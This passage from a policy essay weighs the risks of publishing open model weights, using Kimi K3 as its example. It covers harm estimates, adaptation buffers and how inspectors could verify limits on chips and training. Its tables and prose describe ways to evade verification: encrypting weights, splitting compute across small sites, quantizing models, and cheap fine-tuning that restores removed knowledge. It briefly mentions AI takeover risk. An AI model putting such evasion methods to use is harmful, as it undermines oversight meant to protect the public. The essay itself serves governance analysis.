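Both estimates follow the cheapest model that reaches a certain score, usually a newer and smaller one, rather than the cost of running one particular set of weights. When Gundlach and colleagues looked only at open-weight models and removed the effect of cheaper hardware, they still found a threefold yearly fall, which they attributed to more efficient algorithms. Someone who keeps running K3 will benefit from cheaper chips and better serving software, but has to switch to a later model with the same abilities to benefit from better model design too. Such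 models have tended to arrive quickly. In August 2025 Epoch AI found that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched frontier performance within a year.

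## Whether ageing makes a published model less dangerous

Kimi K3 was more than seven months behind the best hosted models by early December 2026, less than five months after Moonshot published its weights. According to the capability-decay argument, this kind of ageing makes permanent copies tolerable, because old weights become harmless without being recalled. Hosted models usually acquire a dangerous ability months before any open-weight model does, which gives defenders advance warning. Published weights then stay the same while companies fix their software and defenders move on to newer models. A criminal who attacks with a two-year-old model therefore faces defenders whose tools have had two more years of improvement.

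### Months of warning

The policy researcher Helen Toner gave the warning period a name in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025). She called it an "adaptation buffer", a limited time in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and can prepare for it. Roughly:

buffer = date an ability becomes widely available − date people can clearly foresee it

Toner wanted to lengthen the buffer from both ends. Developers can push back the first date by keeping their newest models private for a while, and researchers can bring forward the second with better forecasts, for example from trials that measure how much a model helps people make biological weapons.

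Much of the preparation has little to do with AI. Toner's examples, which she offered as a non-expert's sketch, include helping critical infrastructure operators rework their security, planning how to recover from a large cyberattack, screening orders for synthetic DNA and stockpiling protective equipment.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) sorts such measures into avoidance, defence and remedy, according to when they interrupt an attack. Suppose a criminal uses a model to write emails that trick an arms manufacturer's staff into giving away access to its computers. Avoidance makes the attempt harder or riskier, as when the company hides its employees' contact details or the police prosecute offenders. Defence stops the attempt from succeeding, for instance by training staff to recognise the emails. Remedy limits the damage after a break-in, as planting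 false documents among the real ones can do. None of these measures requires anyone to change or remove the model, so they work even when nobody can recall it.

Defenders can also use the more capable frontier models themselves. Bernardi and colleagues suggested that the balance shifts towards defence if frontier models find and fix software flaws faster than widely available models can exploit them. Toner agreed that this would work in some cases, but treated it as one part of the preparation. Even when a better model writes a patch, someone still has to install it on every affected computer, including those in hospitals.

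The warning period may also be too short. AISI estimated that open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months on hacking. *Some thoughts on open-source AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued for a lag of a year or two, so that the world could prepare for large risks before everyone had the model. If open-weight models caught up, the post proposed a compulsory "responsible disclosure" period, in which defenders could use a model before its developer published the weights.

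How much a head start is worth depends on how quickly defenders work. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, modelled a period in which selected defenders have a model and the public doesn't. The period helps only if they finish putting protection in place before attackers get a comparable model elsewhere and before the public release. If the defenders' and attackers' times vary randomly around fixed averages, in the way that waiting times for radioactive decay do, then:

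chance of success = μ ÷ (μ + λ) × (1 − e<sup>−(μ + λ)τ</sup>)

Here τ is the length of the head start in years, μ is 1 divided by the average number of years defenders need, and λ is 1 divided by the average number of years attackers need. Commey's illustrative value for λ is 0.95, an average of just over a year. With a six-month head start, the formula gives:

| Average time defenders need | μ | Chance of success (arithmetic) |
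|---|---|---|
| About 5 months | 2.5 | 60% |
| 5 years | 0.2 | 8% |

The first value of μ is Commey's, and the second is chosen here to represent a slow countermeasure such as a vaccine programme. Doubling the head start to a year raises the chance for the second value only to 12%. A lag of a few months may therefore be long enough to fix much software, but it is far too short for work that takes years.

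### Waiting for smaller disasters

The blogger Scott Alexander expected people to prepare badly and react strongly. In *Open Questions On Open Weights* (August 2026), he estimated that the best open-weight model was about six months behind the best hosted models, and thought the lag would probably last. He thought open weights added only a limited danger of AI escaping human control. He argued that if the leading companies learned to control their own models, those models would provide six months' warning of a dangerous open-weight model and would still be stronger than it when it arrived.

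Alexander worried more about misuse by people, but he thought governments would deal with it after the first serious damage. Hackers might cause billions of dollars in losses, and then "everyone will panic and ban open-weights AI". He thought it implausible that governments would wait until the internet collapsed.

Alexander applied the same reasoning to biological attacks, though they scared him more. In Wikipedia's list of biological attacks by non-state attackers, the median death toll is zero. He argued that AI would make attackers twice as effective before it made them a thousand times as effective, so an early AI-assisted anthrax campaign might kill two people instead of one. He expected those two deaths to be enough to make the government act.

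He also gave what he considered the strongest counterargument. Bioterrorism is so rare, and AI progress so fast, that nobody might attempt an attack between the two stages. A rough calculation shows when this would matter. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective is a 500-fold increase, or about nine doublings. If effectiveness doubled every four months, which is purely an assumption, nine doublings would take three years. If attempts happen at random, at an average of r a year:

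chance of no attempt in three years = e<sup>−3r</sup>

The chance that no early attack gives a warning is 5% with one attempt a year and 74% with one attempt a decade. Alexander replied that AI would probably make attacks more frequent as well as deadlier, and that hacking alone would get people's attention. The second point is stronger, because hackers attack constantly and their victims usually find out eventually.

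A bigger problem is that the ban Alexander predicted would come after publication. It could stop developers from publishing later models, but it couldn't delete people's existing copies of the model used in the first attack. An early disaster is therefore useful only if the model involved is too weak to cause a much larger disaster and the ban comes before anybody publishes a stronger model. Investigators would also need to discover that the attacker had used AI, which is difficult when the model runs on the attacker's own machine and sends nothing to its developer.

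The warning might not be gradual either. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) observed that a model's measured performance rises smoothly with more training, while the practical problems it can solve may change abruptly. A model might go from giving useless advice about a pathogen to adequate advice without an intermediate stage at which attacks become twice as effective.

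### Dangers that don't depend on rank

Toner bases her argument for preparation on the view that a dangerous ability spreads as it gets older. She distinguishes frontier targets from fixed-capability targets. A government that wants to know who is closest to building the most advanced AI should watch the frontier, but one worried about a novice making smallpox in a garage should ask whether a model gives enough help to succeed. A model that gives enough help today will still do so after developers release a hundred better ones.

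Toner compared this with an imaginary world in which building a nuclear weapon took less and less uranium. Inspectors would begin by watching enrichment plants and end up watching anyone with a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Real bombs still need several kilograms of fissile material. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* cites this physical bottleneck as the reason nuclear controls were at least somewhat enforceable, despite their enormous cost.

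Whether a newer model can defend against an older one depends on what the defender has to do. In a July 2026 Anthropic statement, the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, worried that capable models might let attackers quickly turn viruses into pandemic weapons using widely available materials. He wrote that defence would be "a multi-year operational task in the best case", and gave the example of Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to develop and supply COVID-19 vaccines. A better model might design a vaccine sooner, but factories would still have to make the doses and nurses would have to give them.

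Pilz and colleagues wrote that even a very capable model for predicting protein structures might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker model. In such a field, the defender's newer model may be better in every respect and still not help in time.

Amodei presented his claim as a worry that tests should settle, and his company sells hosted models that compete with open-weight ones. The claim about attackers is also much less certain than the claim that defenders need longer to produce and distribute a new vaccine than open-weight models take to catch up with hosted ones. Alexander's list of failed attacks suggests that most people who try to make biological weapons are bad at it, and a model can't give them manual skill in the laboratory.

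### An estimate of deaths from open release

In *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?* (2025), the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt considers models that could significantly help someone with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make biological weapons. He estimates that publishing the weights of such models would kill about 100,000 more people a year in expectation than if no developer published them and hosted ones had good safeguards. This figure is an average over many possible outcomes, in most of which nobody dies.

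Most of the expected deaths come from a small chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which by Greenblatt's figure killed about 30 million people. He thought publication would raise the yearly chance of such a pandemic by "somewhat more than 0.1%". The inputs and the result can be compared:

30 million deaths × 0.1% = 30,000 deaths a year

100,000 deaths ÷ 30 million deaths = 0.33% a year

To reach 100,000, the extra yearly chance has to be about one in 300, or the average pandemic has to be deadlier than COVID-19. Greenblatt stressed that a few extreme outcomes account for much of the expected harm, which may explain the difference. He valued each life at $1 million to $10 million, partly to allow for wider economic damage, which put the cost at $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. He doubted that the ordinary economic benefits of publication were that large.

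The estimate depends mainly on how many people would attempt such an attack with some competence, and nobody knows that number. One commenter thought 0.1% was too low. Another pointed out that terrorists already have cheap ways of doing enormous damage and rarely use them. Greenblatt replied that a small number of slightly competent attempts would be enough to justify such a low probability. He believed relevant experts would give a similar figure, but no experiment supports the estimate.

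Even so, Greenblatt didn't campaign against publishing models at this level. He put the chance of AI systems taking control from humanity at roughly 30% and thought open weights would reduce it by helping safety researchers outside AI companies and showing the public what AI could do. A commenter objected that safety researchers had barely used the largest open-weight models. Greenblatt expected publication to become harmful on balance once models could speed up AI research by about 50%, or copy and sustain themselves without human help.

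He also gives a reason why old weights might become more dangerous. Over time researchers will design more dangerous viruses, and some of the details will become public. O'Brien and colleagues found that a model can answer questions about biology it never learned if the user supplies a summary of the relevant paper. Somebody with a model from 2026 could therefore give it papers from 2030.

Greenblatt thought that strict checks on orders for synthetic DNA could remove most of the risk at this level of ability, and that far better biological defences could eventually remove all of it. So old weights can become less dangerous when somebody builds screening systems or vaccine factories, but the release of a better model doesn't achieve this by itself.

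### Cheaper access to the same ability

Pilz and colleagues expect cheaper computing and better training methods to have two effects at once. More people can afford a model with a given level of performance (the access effect), and people who keep spending the same amount get a better model than before (the performance effect). *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker, Anderljung and Dafoe, 2020) had introduced both terms and applied them to models that need less training data.

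The access effect can be very large. Training a program to recognise objects in a standard set of photographs with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. But the companies that spend the most benefit from the same improvements, so they can stay ahead while their earlier achievements spread. People who say that published models decay are describing the performance effect, while people who fear a fixed ability are describing the access effect, so both can be right about the same model.

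Publishing the weights removes the cost of training altogether, which leaves the cost of running the model. According to Pilz and colleagues, the computing power that a dollar buys in AI chips had been doubling about every two years. At the rental price of $3 an hour assumed earlier, the 64 accelerators that Moonshot recommends for Kimi K3 would cost:

| Years after release | Cost per hour (arithmetic) |
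|---|---|
| 0 | $192 |
| 2 | $96 |
| 4 | $48 |
| 6 | $24 |

This counts only better chips. Newer, smaller models that match K3 would cut the cost much faster. It makes little difference to the victim whether the attacker used the old weights on cheaper hardware or a small new model with the same ability.

The performance effect can also end. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better program is hardly more useful. Pilz and colleagues call this a performance ceiling, and they expect smaller developers to catch up when the leaders reach one. If giving instructions for a known pathogen has such a ceiling, a later model will be no better at it than an earlier one that has reached the ceiling. The leading companies could still run many more copies of their models for defence, but this helps only if the defenders lack computing power.

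### A simple model of monthly harm

These arguments fit into a small formula:

monthly harm = able misusers × harm per misuser × gap

gap = what the model can do − what defences can stop (never below zero)

An able misuser is someone with the weights, enough hardware, the necessary skill and a wish to do harm. The gap is 1 on the day of release. The harm per misuser is the constant amount each would do in a month at a gap of 1. The model's rank doesn't appear in the formula, so a newer frontier model reduces the harm from an old one only if defenders use it to close the gap. Misusers may switch to a newer model, but the harm then comes from that model.

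Suppose that cheaper computing doubles the number of able misusers every year. In the first case, the model finds flaws in software. Companies fix them quickly, and the gap halves every three months. After t months:

harm compared with release day = 2<sup>t/12</sup> × (1/2)<sup>t/3</sup> = (1/2)<sup>t/4</sup>

Harm therefore halves every four months, even though the number of misusers grows.

In the second case, the model helps people make a pathogen, and countermeasures take five years. The gap closes at a steady rate over those 60 months:

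harm compared with release day = 2<sup>t/12</sup> × (1 − t/60)

The table sets the harm on release day at 100 in each case, so it shows how each danger changes over time, not which is larger. The fourth column repeats the software case, except that 5% of the gap never closes because some owners never install the fixes.

| Months after release | Able misusers | Software flaws | Software flaws, 5% never fixed | Pathogen |
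|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1× | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 12 | 2× | 12.5 | 22 | 160 |
| 24 | 4× | 1.6 | 21 | 240 |
| 36 | 8× | 0.2 | 40 | 320 |
| 48 | 16× | 0.02 | 80 | 320 |
| 60 | 32× | 0.003 | 160 | 0 |

In the pathogen case, expected harm more than triples before it falls, even though defences improve every month. Harm rises whenever the number of misusers grows by a larger percentage than the gap shrinks. The capability-decay argument works well for software that everyone updates, but even a small share of machines that don't get updates changes the result. In the fourth column, harm falls by nearly 80% in the first year but rises above its starting level in the fifth year.

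The numbers are invented, and the most doubtful is the doubling of misusers, because cheaper hardware removes only one obstacle and most people who could run a dangerous model have no wish to hurt anyone. If the number of able misusers levelled off after two years at four times its starting value, the pathogen case would peak at 240 and the neglected machines would keep the software case at about 20.

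Commey's model differs in two ways. First, harm can rise more than in proportion to the gap, because attackers with a large advantage may do disproportionate damage. If harm rose with the square of the gap, the pathogen case would peak at about 144 after roughly two years, so the pattern would remain but the increase would be much smaller. Second, Commey counts casual misuse separately, as a steady harm that doesn't depend on the gap. This would keep harm in the software case from falling to zero, much as the neglected machines do.

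Commey also counts the benefits of publication, which the formula here leaves out. He compared four policies, from keeping a model hosted to publishing it with minimal restrictions, under 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Each policy was best under some combinations. Keeping the model hosted was best in 18% of them, but that share ranged from 8% to 32% when he narrowed or widened the assumptions. The percentages therefore depend on his choice of assumptions and can't be used as probabilities.

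### If progress at the frontier stops

If governments agreed to halt progress at the frontier, published models would stop falling in rank. K3 was about three months behind when Moonshot published it. Using the earlier illustrative assumption that the length of task the frontier can handle doubles every four months:

on release day: 1 ÷ 2<sup>(3 ÷ 4)</sup> = 59% of the frontier's task length

a year later, with progress: 1 ÷ 2<sup>(15 ÷ 4)</sup> = 7%

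a year later, if the frontier had halted on release day: 59%

The capability-decay argument is weaker under an agreement to limit AI, which is where it matters most. The argument is that permanent copies are harmless because better models overtake them, and this depends on continued progress. An agreement would end that progress, so the copies would keep the rank they had on the day it took effect.

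Published models could even gain on the frontier during a pause. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a mathematical study of pauses, assumes that a developer six months behind the leader catches up about twelve months into a pause that both observe, as knowledge spreads from the leader. The twelve months is an input to the study's calculations, not a measurement. On this assumption, if the trailing developer were also free to publish its weights, the adaptation buffer would disappear in about a year.

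The access effect would continue too, unless the agreement covered chips and research. Pilz and colleagues warned that more and more people would become able to develop dangerous models during a long pause. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed to train a model of given ability by a factor of 3 to 60 a year. He also warns that users may raise a finished model's abilities by running it longer on each problem. A halt on training would prevent neither, so he would also restrict some research.

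Defenders could keep working during a halt, however. The worldwide moratorium on advanced AI considered in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) would still permit narrow AI systems for biology and medicine. Defenders could also keep using the hosted models that were ahead when the halt began. No new model would arrive with abilities they hadn't prepared for. They could use K3 to look for flaws in their own software, fix what it found and expect the fixes to last longer than they would during rapid progress.

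Whether that is enough depends on how much defenders had been relying on newer models. In the software case, harm from a published model would change as follows if a halt slowed the repairs:

| The gap halves every | Harm from the old model (arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| 3 months | Halves every 4 months |
| 6 months | Halves every 12 months |
| 12 months | Stays at its release-day level |
| 24 months | Doubles every 24 months |

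The starting gap may already be large. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (2026) argues that existing models already strain existing defences, especially when connected to good tools. The pathogen case might change less. Clinical trials, factories and stockpiles take years whether or not AI progresses, and a halt would leave more time to finish them before the next danger appeared.

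Stopping new releases also has a large benefit, because every new open-weight model can reopen the gap. If one fully reopened it every four months, harm in the software case would never fall below half its original level and would grow with the number of misusers. An old model that has stopped ageing may well be less dangerous than a series of newer ones.

The timing of the halt therefore matters a great deal. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) models a developer that pauses while computing power keeps growing. Waiting prolongs the danger from the developer's existing model, but the developer then passes more quickly through the riskier stages that follow. In the main scenario, a 12-month pause at the start adds 0.028 to the model's measure of accumulated risk during the wait and removes 0.201 afterwards. A pause that begins in about the thirteenth month leaves the total unchanged,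 and a later one increases it. The study assumes that danger rises only in proportion to the speed of progress, and it covers a developer's own models, not published ones. But waiting poses much the same danger with published models. If a halt begins after somebody has published a very dangerous model, defenders have to cope with that model for as long as the halt lasts, whereas a halt that begins while every published model is fairly weak leaves them only weak models to defend against.

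Barnett's plan for a halt would let people keep running existing models, on the assumption that none is catastrophically dangerous. If one were, he writes, governments would have to monitor even small groups of chips capable of running it, which might be prohibitively difficult. He describes the release of such a model as "almost impossible" to reverse.

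## What inspectors could still check after weights have spread

Once people hold copies of a dangerous model, governments could still agree to forbid keeping the weights, running them at all, running many copies at once, or training the model further. Inspectors would have far more evidence to check for some of these bans than for others.

| What the agreement limits | What an inspector could observe | How a violator could hide it |
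|---|---|---|
| Holding the weights | A file on a drive, if the inspector has the drive and can read it | Encrypt or alter the file, or keep the drive elsewhere |
| Running the model | A machine or small group of accelerators, and the electricity they use | Compress the model, accept a slower machine, or describe the work as something else |
| Running it at scale | Chip purchases, large buildings, power, cooling and network traffic | Split the work among many small sites, or pass it off as permitted work |
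| Training it further | Accelerators exchanging large amounts of data for hours or months | Keep the training short, or use only a few chips |

### Why nobody can verify a ban on possession

An inspector searching for Kimi K3 would have to find 1.56 terabytes of data, which fits on one drive. An unplugged drive emits no radiation and uses no power. A search program could recognise an exact copy of Moonshot's files, but not if the owner had encrypted them, or scrambled them so that only someone with the key can read them. Well-encrypted data looks like random noise, so the inspector couldn't tell whether a drive held K3 or a company's payroll records. The owner could also hand over the key to one drive and hide a second.

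Inspectors could demand the encryption keys to every drive in a country, but no government would open its military and intelligence files to a rival. Even a complete search of the country would miss copies of the weights stored abroad.

A government can let inspectors watch it erase a copy of the weights, but it can't show that this was the last one. With plutonium, inspectors can at least compare production with stocks. Cyberweapons are a closer parallel because they are also software. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager et al., Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, July 2025) describes robust agreements against creating cyberweapons as infeasible because states can develop and stockpile them in secret. Published weights are even easier to stockpile because someone else has already developed them.

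A ban on possessing the weights could still be useful within a country, though it couldn't reassure a government that its rivals had obeyed. Reputable companies would stop selling access to the model, police could act when they came across a copy, and informants could report people who kept one.

### How many chips one copy needs

To run a model at a useful speed, an accelerator has to read the weights very quickly, so operators normally keep them in the accelerators' own memory. Nvidia's H100, a widely used accelerator, has 80 gigabytes. K3's weights take up about 1,400 gigabytes at 4 bits each, so one copy needs:

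1,400 gigabytes ÷ 80 gigabytes = 17.5, so at least 18 accelerators

That minimum excludes working memory, which the model needs for intermediate results and for keeping track of the text it is processing. Eighteen H100s would have only 40 gigabytes left for it. The published files would need 20 H100s because Moonshot stores some weights at higher precision. At the rental price assumed earlier, $3 an hour for each H100, that would cost $60 an hour.

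Quantization, distillation and newer hardware all reduce the number:

| Model | Memory for the weights | Accelerators with 80 GB | Accelerators with 288 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| K3 at 4 bits per weight | 1,400 GB | 18 | 5 |
| Unsloth's nominally 1-bit K3 | 594 GB | 8 | 3 |
| A distilled model with 120 billion weights at 4 bits | 60 GB | 1 | 1 |

Of the smaller versions, the 1-bit one is less accurate, and a distilled model has to be trained and would probably lack some of K3's abilities. But an owner who accepts much slower answers can avoid accelerators almost entirely by keeping the weights in a server's ordinary memory.

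The most detailed proposal for limiting hardware comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that fears advanced AI will cause human extinction. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty in which the United States and China would lead a coalition to halt progress towards AI far more capable than people. Its members would have to place every large group of AI chips in a declared facility open to inspectors. "Large" means more computing speed or more accelerator memory than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The memory limit is:

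16 × 80 gigabytes = 1,280 gigabytes

K3 at 4 bits exceeds this limit by 120 gigabytes, so under the draft anyone who ran it entirely on accelerators would have to use a declared facility. This is a coincidence, since the draft appeared eight months before K3. Newer chips wouldn't help someone evade the rule, because five accelerators with 288 gigabytes each have 1,440 gigabytes, which is also over the limit. Quantizing the model further would help, because the 1-bit version takes up less than half of the permitted memory.

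Inspectors would also have little chance of catching someone who secretly ran a single copy of K3, even the full-size version. Scher and colleagues think that a data centre with 100,000 H100s is hard to hide and that intelligence services could probably find one with 10,000. They are unsure about 1,000 and expect the search to become quite difficult below 100.

### Ways of checking what chips do

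Inspectors can do more about large-scale use. Copying weights doesn't produce more accelerators, and as Baker pointed out, only a handful of firms make most of the advanced ones.

Harack and colleagues asked whether governments could verify rules about AI even under unfavourable conditions. They assumed that developers will be able to train large models across many small data centres, that better methods will quickly increase what each chip can do, that armies and spies will use AI for secret work, and that treaties might have to cover this work. They concluded that governments couldn't verify rules on data-centre computing today, but could after about five years of serious effort.

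The proposals in the two works overlap, and some parts are much closer to being ready than others.

| Mechanism | What it would involve | What exists and what needs development |
|---|---|---|
| Chip accounting | Inspectors compare sales records and declared stocks with the chips they find | Makers and distributors have sales records, but governments would need to build a full register |
| Data-centre inspection | People, cameras and sensors check the chips, power use and network connections | Inspectors could start with existing equipment, but need better ways to detect tampering |
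| Checks on declared workloads | The operator describes each job, and inspectors confirm the description | Some leading chips have useful security features, but the complete system doesn't exist |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Staff answer inspectors' questions or report violations | Governments could set this up fairly quickly, but people may lie or stay silent |

Accounting for chips is closer to nuclear material accountancy than anything inspectors could do with weights, because every chip is a physical object that somebody made and sold. Under the American institute's draft, each country would have 120 days to list its large clusters, with serial numbers where available, and would update the list at least every 90 days. It would give 14 days' notice before moving chips, and would keep counting broken ones until inspectors had confirmed their destruction. The register could miss chips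 sold before it began, which Scher and colleagues would look for through old sales records, power use, intelligence and police work.

A list of chips doesn't show what their owners do with them. Checks on workloads are meant to show this without revealing an operator's secrets. The methods that Harack and colleagues describe rely on cryptographic commitments, short strings that a computer calculates from a file. Anyone who later receives the file can recalculate the string to confirm that nobody has changed the file, but the string alone doesn't reveal the file's contents.

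While a data centre was running, its equipment would produce commitments for the code, weights and other data it used. The operator would later send the files themselves to a neutral data centre that both sides had built and inspected. A program there would confirm that the files matched the commitments, then test whether the work had followed the rules. Only the test result would leave the neutral data centre. In principle, inspectors could use the same test to check whether a declared data centre had been running K3.

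Harack and colleagues describe two ways to produce the commitments. The first uses confidential computing, a set of security features already available on some leading chips. Adding new features to chips would take years, and a government might be unable to tell whether a foreign manufacturer had also added a way to spy. The second uses separate equipment that records the traffic between chips. Engineers might be able to build this in as little as several months, but nobody knows how difficult or expensive it would be to install at scale.

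The neutral data centre may be the hardest part. Governments could start building one now, but Harack and colleagues know of no public, robust solution to some of its security problems. It would hold files that several intelligence services would want to steal, and each side would have to trust a building that the other had helped build.

Even a perfect check of declared data centres would miss undeclared chips. Powerful gaming graphics cards are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips. Harack and colleagues think an agreement might have to cover the best of these cards or limit their AI performance. Exempting them would make the agreement much easier to carry out, but would leave a significant share of AI work outside it.

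Whistleblowers could help inspectors find undeclared sites, since a secret data centre needs technicians, suppliers and managers, any of whom might report it. Scher and colleagues would forbid retaliation against whistleblowers, give them anonymous ways to report, and offer asylum to them and their families. Harack and colleagues favour interviews and other checks on personnel as additional evidence, but consider them too unreliable to support an agreement on their own.

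A credible report could lead to a challenge inspection, in which a country must admit inspectors to a suspected site within 24 hours. But the draft requires the coalition's executive council to approve each inspection by consensus. The council's first members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of its own territory. Scher and colleagues expect both countries to keep using their own intelligence services, which reduces this weakness but doesn't remove it.

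These judgments all come from design studies backed by very few field trials. Scher and colleagues describe their numerical limits as guesses, and say that nuclear and chemical treaties show such measures are feasible but don't guarantee they would work for AI. They are confident that intelligence services could find 10,000 chips, which is plausible because a site of that size uses a lot of power and equipment. The claim would be more convincing if a government had hidden such a cluster and challenged inspectors to find it. The five-year estimate from Harack and colleagues also calls for caution because it assumes both political will and successful engineering.

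### Further training of published models

The draft by Scher and colleagues limits how much anyone may further train models that are already public, but does not try to ban their use. They counted between 50 and 100 models in mid-2025 whose training had exceeded the limit they propose for new ones, and many of these had open weights. They write that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them".

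The draft measures training in operations, each a single addition or multiplication. Developers could not use more than 10<sup>24</sup> operations to train a new model, or more than 10<sup>23</sup> to train an existing one further. They would have to report any training above 10<sup>22</sup> operations in advance and get approval from American and Chinese inspectors. By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations and two years to perform 10<sup>24</sup>. So a group just small enough to escape inspection would need about 73 days to reach the limit for further training of an existing model.

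The experiments on safeguards show which changes this would prevent. The draft's estimate implies:

16 chips × 7.3 days × 24 hours ≈ 2,800 chip-hours for 10<sup>22</sup> operations

At that rate, which assumes that the chips work very efficiently, earlier examples would have used at most:

| Change to an existing model | Chip-hours | Operations (arithmetic) | Share of the 10<sup>23</sup> limit |
|---|---|---|---|
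| Teaching Qwen to reason in steps (Muennighoff and colleagues) | 7 | 2.5 × 10<sup>19</sup> | 0.025% |
| Restoring filtered biology knowledge (O'Brien and colleagues) | 34 | 1.2 × 10<sup>20</sup> | 0.12% |
| Spending $1 million at $3 per chip-hour (OpenAI's assumed attacker) | 333,000 | 1.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 1,200% |

The limit would therefore prohibit an expensive overhaul but permit cheap changes, including some that restore knowledge a developer had left out. The models in the first two rows are much smaller than K3, so the same training would take more computing on K3. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per weight for each token. Training all of K3 on the 305 million tokens that O'Brien and colleagues used would take:

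6 × 2.8 trillion weights × 305 million tokens ≈ 5 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations

That is only 5% of the limit, and half the amount that would require approval. But the training would normally need more accelerator memory than the draft allows outside declared facilities, so inspectors might still see it. To protect the safeguards in large published models, negotiators could set a much lower limit for training in declared facilities. This wouldn't protect the safeguards in small models, because people can fine-tune those on a few chips at home.

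The speed at which chips exchange data could help inspectors distinguish training from ordinary use, because training with 2025 methods requires much faster exchange than running a finished model does. Scher and colleagues suggest connecting chips with slow cables, so that a data centre could run an old model but couldn't efficiently train a new one. They find it much harder to verify that people are using an existing model only for harmless work, because harmful and harmless requests can run on the same chips in the same way.

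The training limit also doesn't cover better instructions or tools, because these leave the weights unchanged. The draft's technical body would watch for such improvements and could revise the limits, but it couldn't stop someone from using a better method with a copy of the model at home.

More efficient training would gradually weaken the rules on hardware too. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to train a model of given ability falls threefold each year. A limit of 16 H100s would have to fall at the same rate to give the same protection:

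| Years after the agreement | Equivalent limit (arithmetic) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 16 H100s |
| 1 | 5.3 |
| 2 | 1.8 |
| 3 | 0.6 |

After three years, inspectors would need to monitor individual chips, so the draft also restricts research into more efficient training. Finke (2026) likewise warns in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* that limiting only training compute wouldn't pause AI development, because better data and methods would keep improving the models. The restriction on research is probably the hardest part of the plan to verify, since a few people can develop an idea with ordinary computers.

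### Which harms need visible hardware

Someone who wants written advice on making a weapon needs very little computing. Suppose the advice, including follow-up questions, takes 50,000 tokens, and the person has a slow machine that produces one token per second:

50,000 tokens ÷ 1 token per second ≈ 14 hours

No inspector would notice a server running overnight.

A campaign by thousands of AI agents (copies of a model that each carry out long tasks using software tools) is a different matter. Suppose that the 64 accelerators Moonshot recommends for K3 could support 100 agents at once, which is purely an assumption. For 5,000 agents, the operator would need:

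5,000 ÷ 100 × 64 = 3,200 accelerators

These would cost $100 million at the draft's 2025 price for H100s. If each used 1.5 kilowatts including cooling, together they would draw nearly 5 megawatts.

| Use of a published model | Hardware | Could inspectors detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| Written advice on a weapon | One slow server, or up to 8 H100s for the 1-bit K3 | Almost certainly not |
| An attack on a small company's network | Roughly 8 to 64 accelerators | Probably not from the hardware |
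| 5,000 agents working at once | About 3,200 accelerators on the assumptions above | Possibly, especially with sales records |
| 50,000 agents working at once | About 32,000 accelerators | Probably |

Running 5,000 agents would take 3,200 chips. Scher and colleagues think intelligence services could find a site with 10,000 chips but are unsure about one with 1,000. An operator could also divide the 3,200 chips among 50 sites of 64 each, because agents working on separate tasks don't need fast connections to one another. The operator would still have to acquire all the chips, so chip accounting might reveal an operation that a search for large buildings would miss. Chip accounting would be less useful against a company that already owned the chips for legitimate work and secretly used them for something else.

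Hacking appears in several rows because attacks vary widely in scale. AISI and CAISI found that K3 could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had a way in, and someone could attempt that with one group of accelerators. Attacking thousands of companies in the same week would take far more hardware, so limiting large-scale use could reduce the total damage even though it wouldn't stop individual attacks.

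### The floor set by published models

Negotiators therefore can't credibly set a capability limit below what people can already do by running the best published model on hardware too small for inspectors to find.

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would possess a model as good at hacking as K3. Each would have to assume that the other had kept K3, and neither could prove that it hadn't. If they agreed instead that nobody would train a much better model, inspectors could look for the chips and power such training requires. The two countries could also limit how many copies of K3 anyone ran, provided the limit was high enough for violations to show up in purchases, power use or data centres.

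A government can still limit a hosted model that is more capable than any published one, if the developer has kept the model's weights in a few secure data centres. It can restrict access to the model or supervise the deletion of the weights. Nobody could entirely rule out a stolen copy, but inspectors would have a short list of places and people to check, which would be useless if the weights were published.

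The floor set by published models rises when a developer publishes a more capable one. It can also rise without a new release, for example when someone quantizes K3 to fit on fewer chips, finds a better way to use it, or fine-tunes it cheaply and shares the result. Negotiators should therefore leave some margin above what published models can do on the day of signing, to allow for later improvements to them.

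They also need to plan for a country that leaves. Finke recommends four months' notice of withdrawal, because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about that long. Scher and colleagues would require 12 months, during which the departing country would give up its large chip clusters or make them unusable. With K3 already public, a country that kept its chips could load the weights and start using AI at scale as soon as the inspectors left, without training anything first.

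## How governments and developers have treated the decision to publish

The easiest time to keep that floor from rising is before a developer publishes a stronger model. If officials and companies regarded publication as a point of no return, they would test models before publishing their weights, hold them to a stricter standard than hosted models, and give someone the authority to stop a release. American officials did little of this before 2026. Some of the clearest examples came from Chinese companies late that year.

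### American policy before 2026

In its July 2024 report, NTIA advised the US government not to restrict open-weight models yet, but to monitor them by collecting and evaluating evidence, and to stay ready to act. It thought there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be. This advice is sensible when a government can correct its mistakes later, but NTIA had noted that proof of a serious danger might come only after release.

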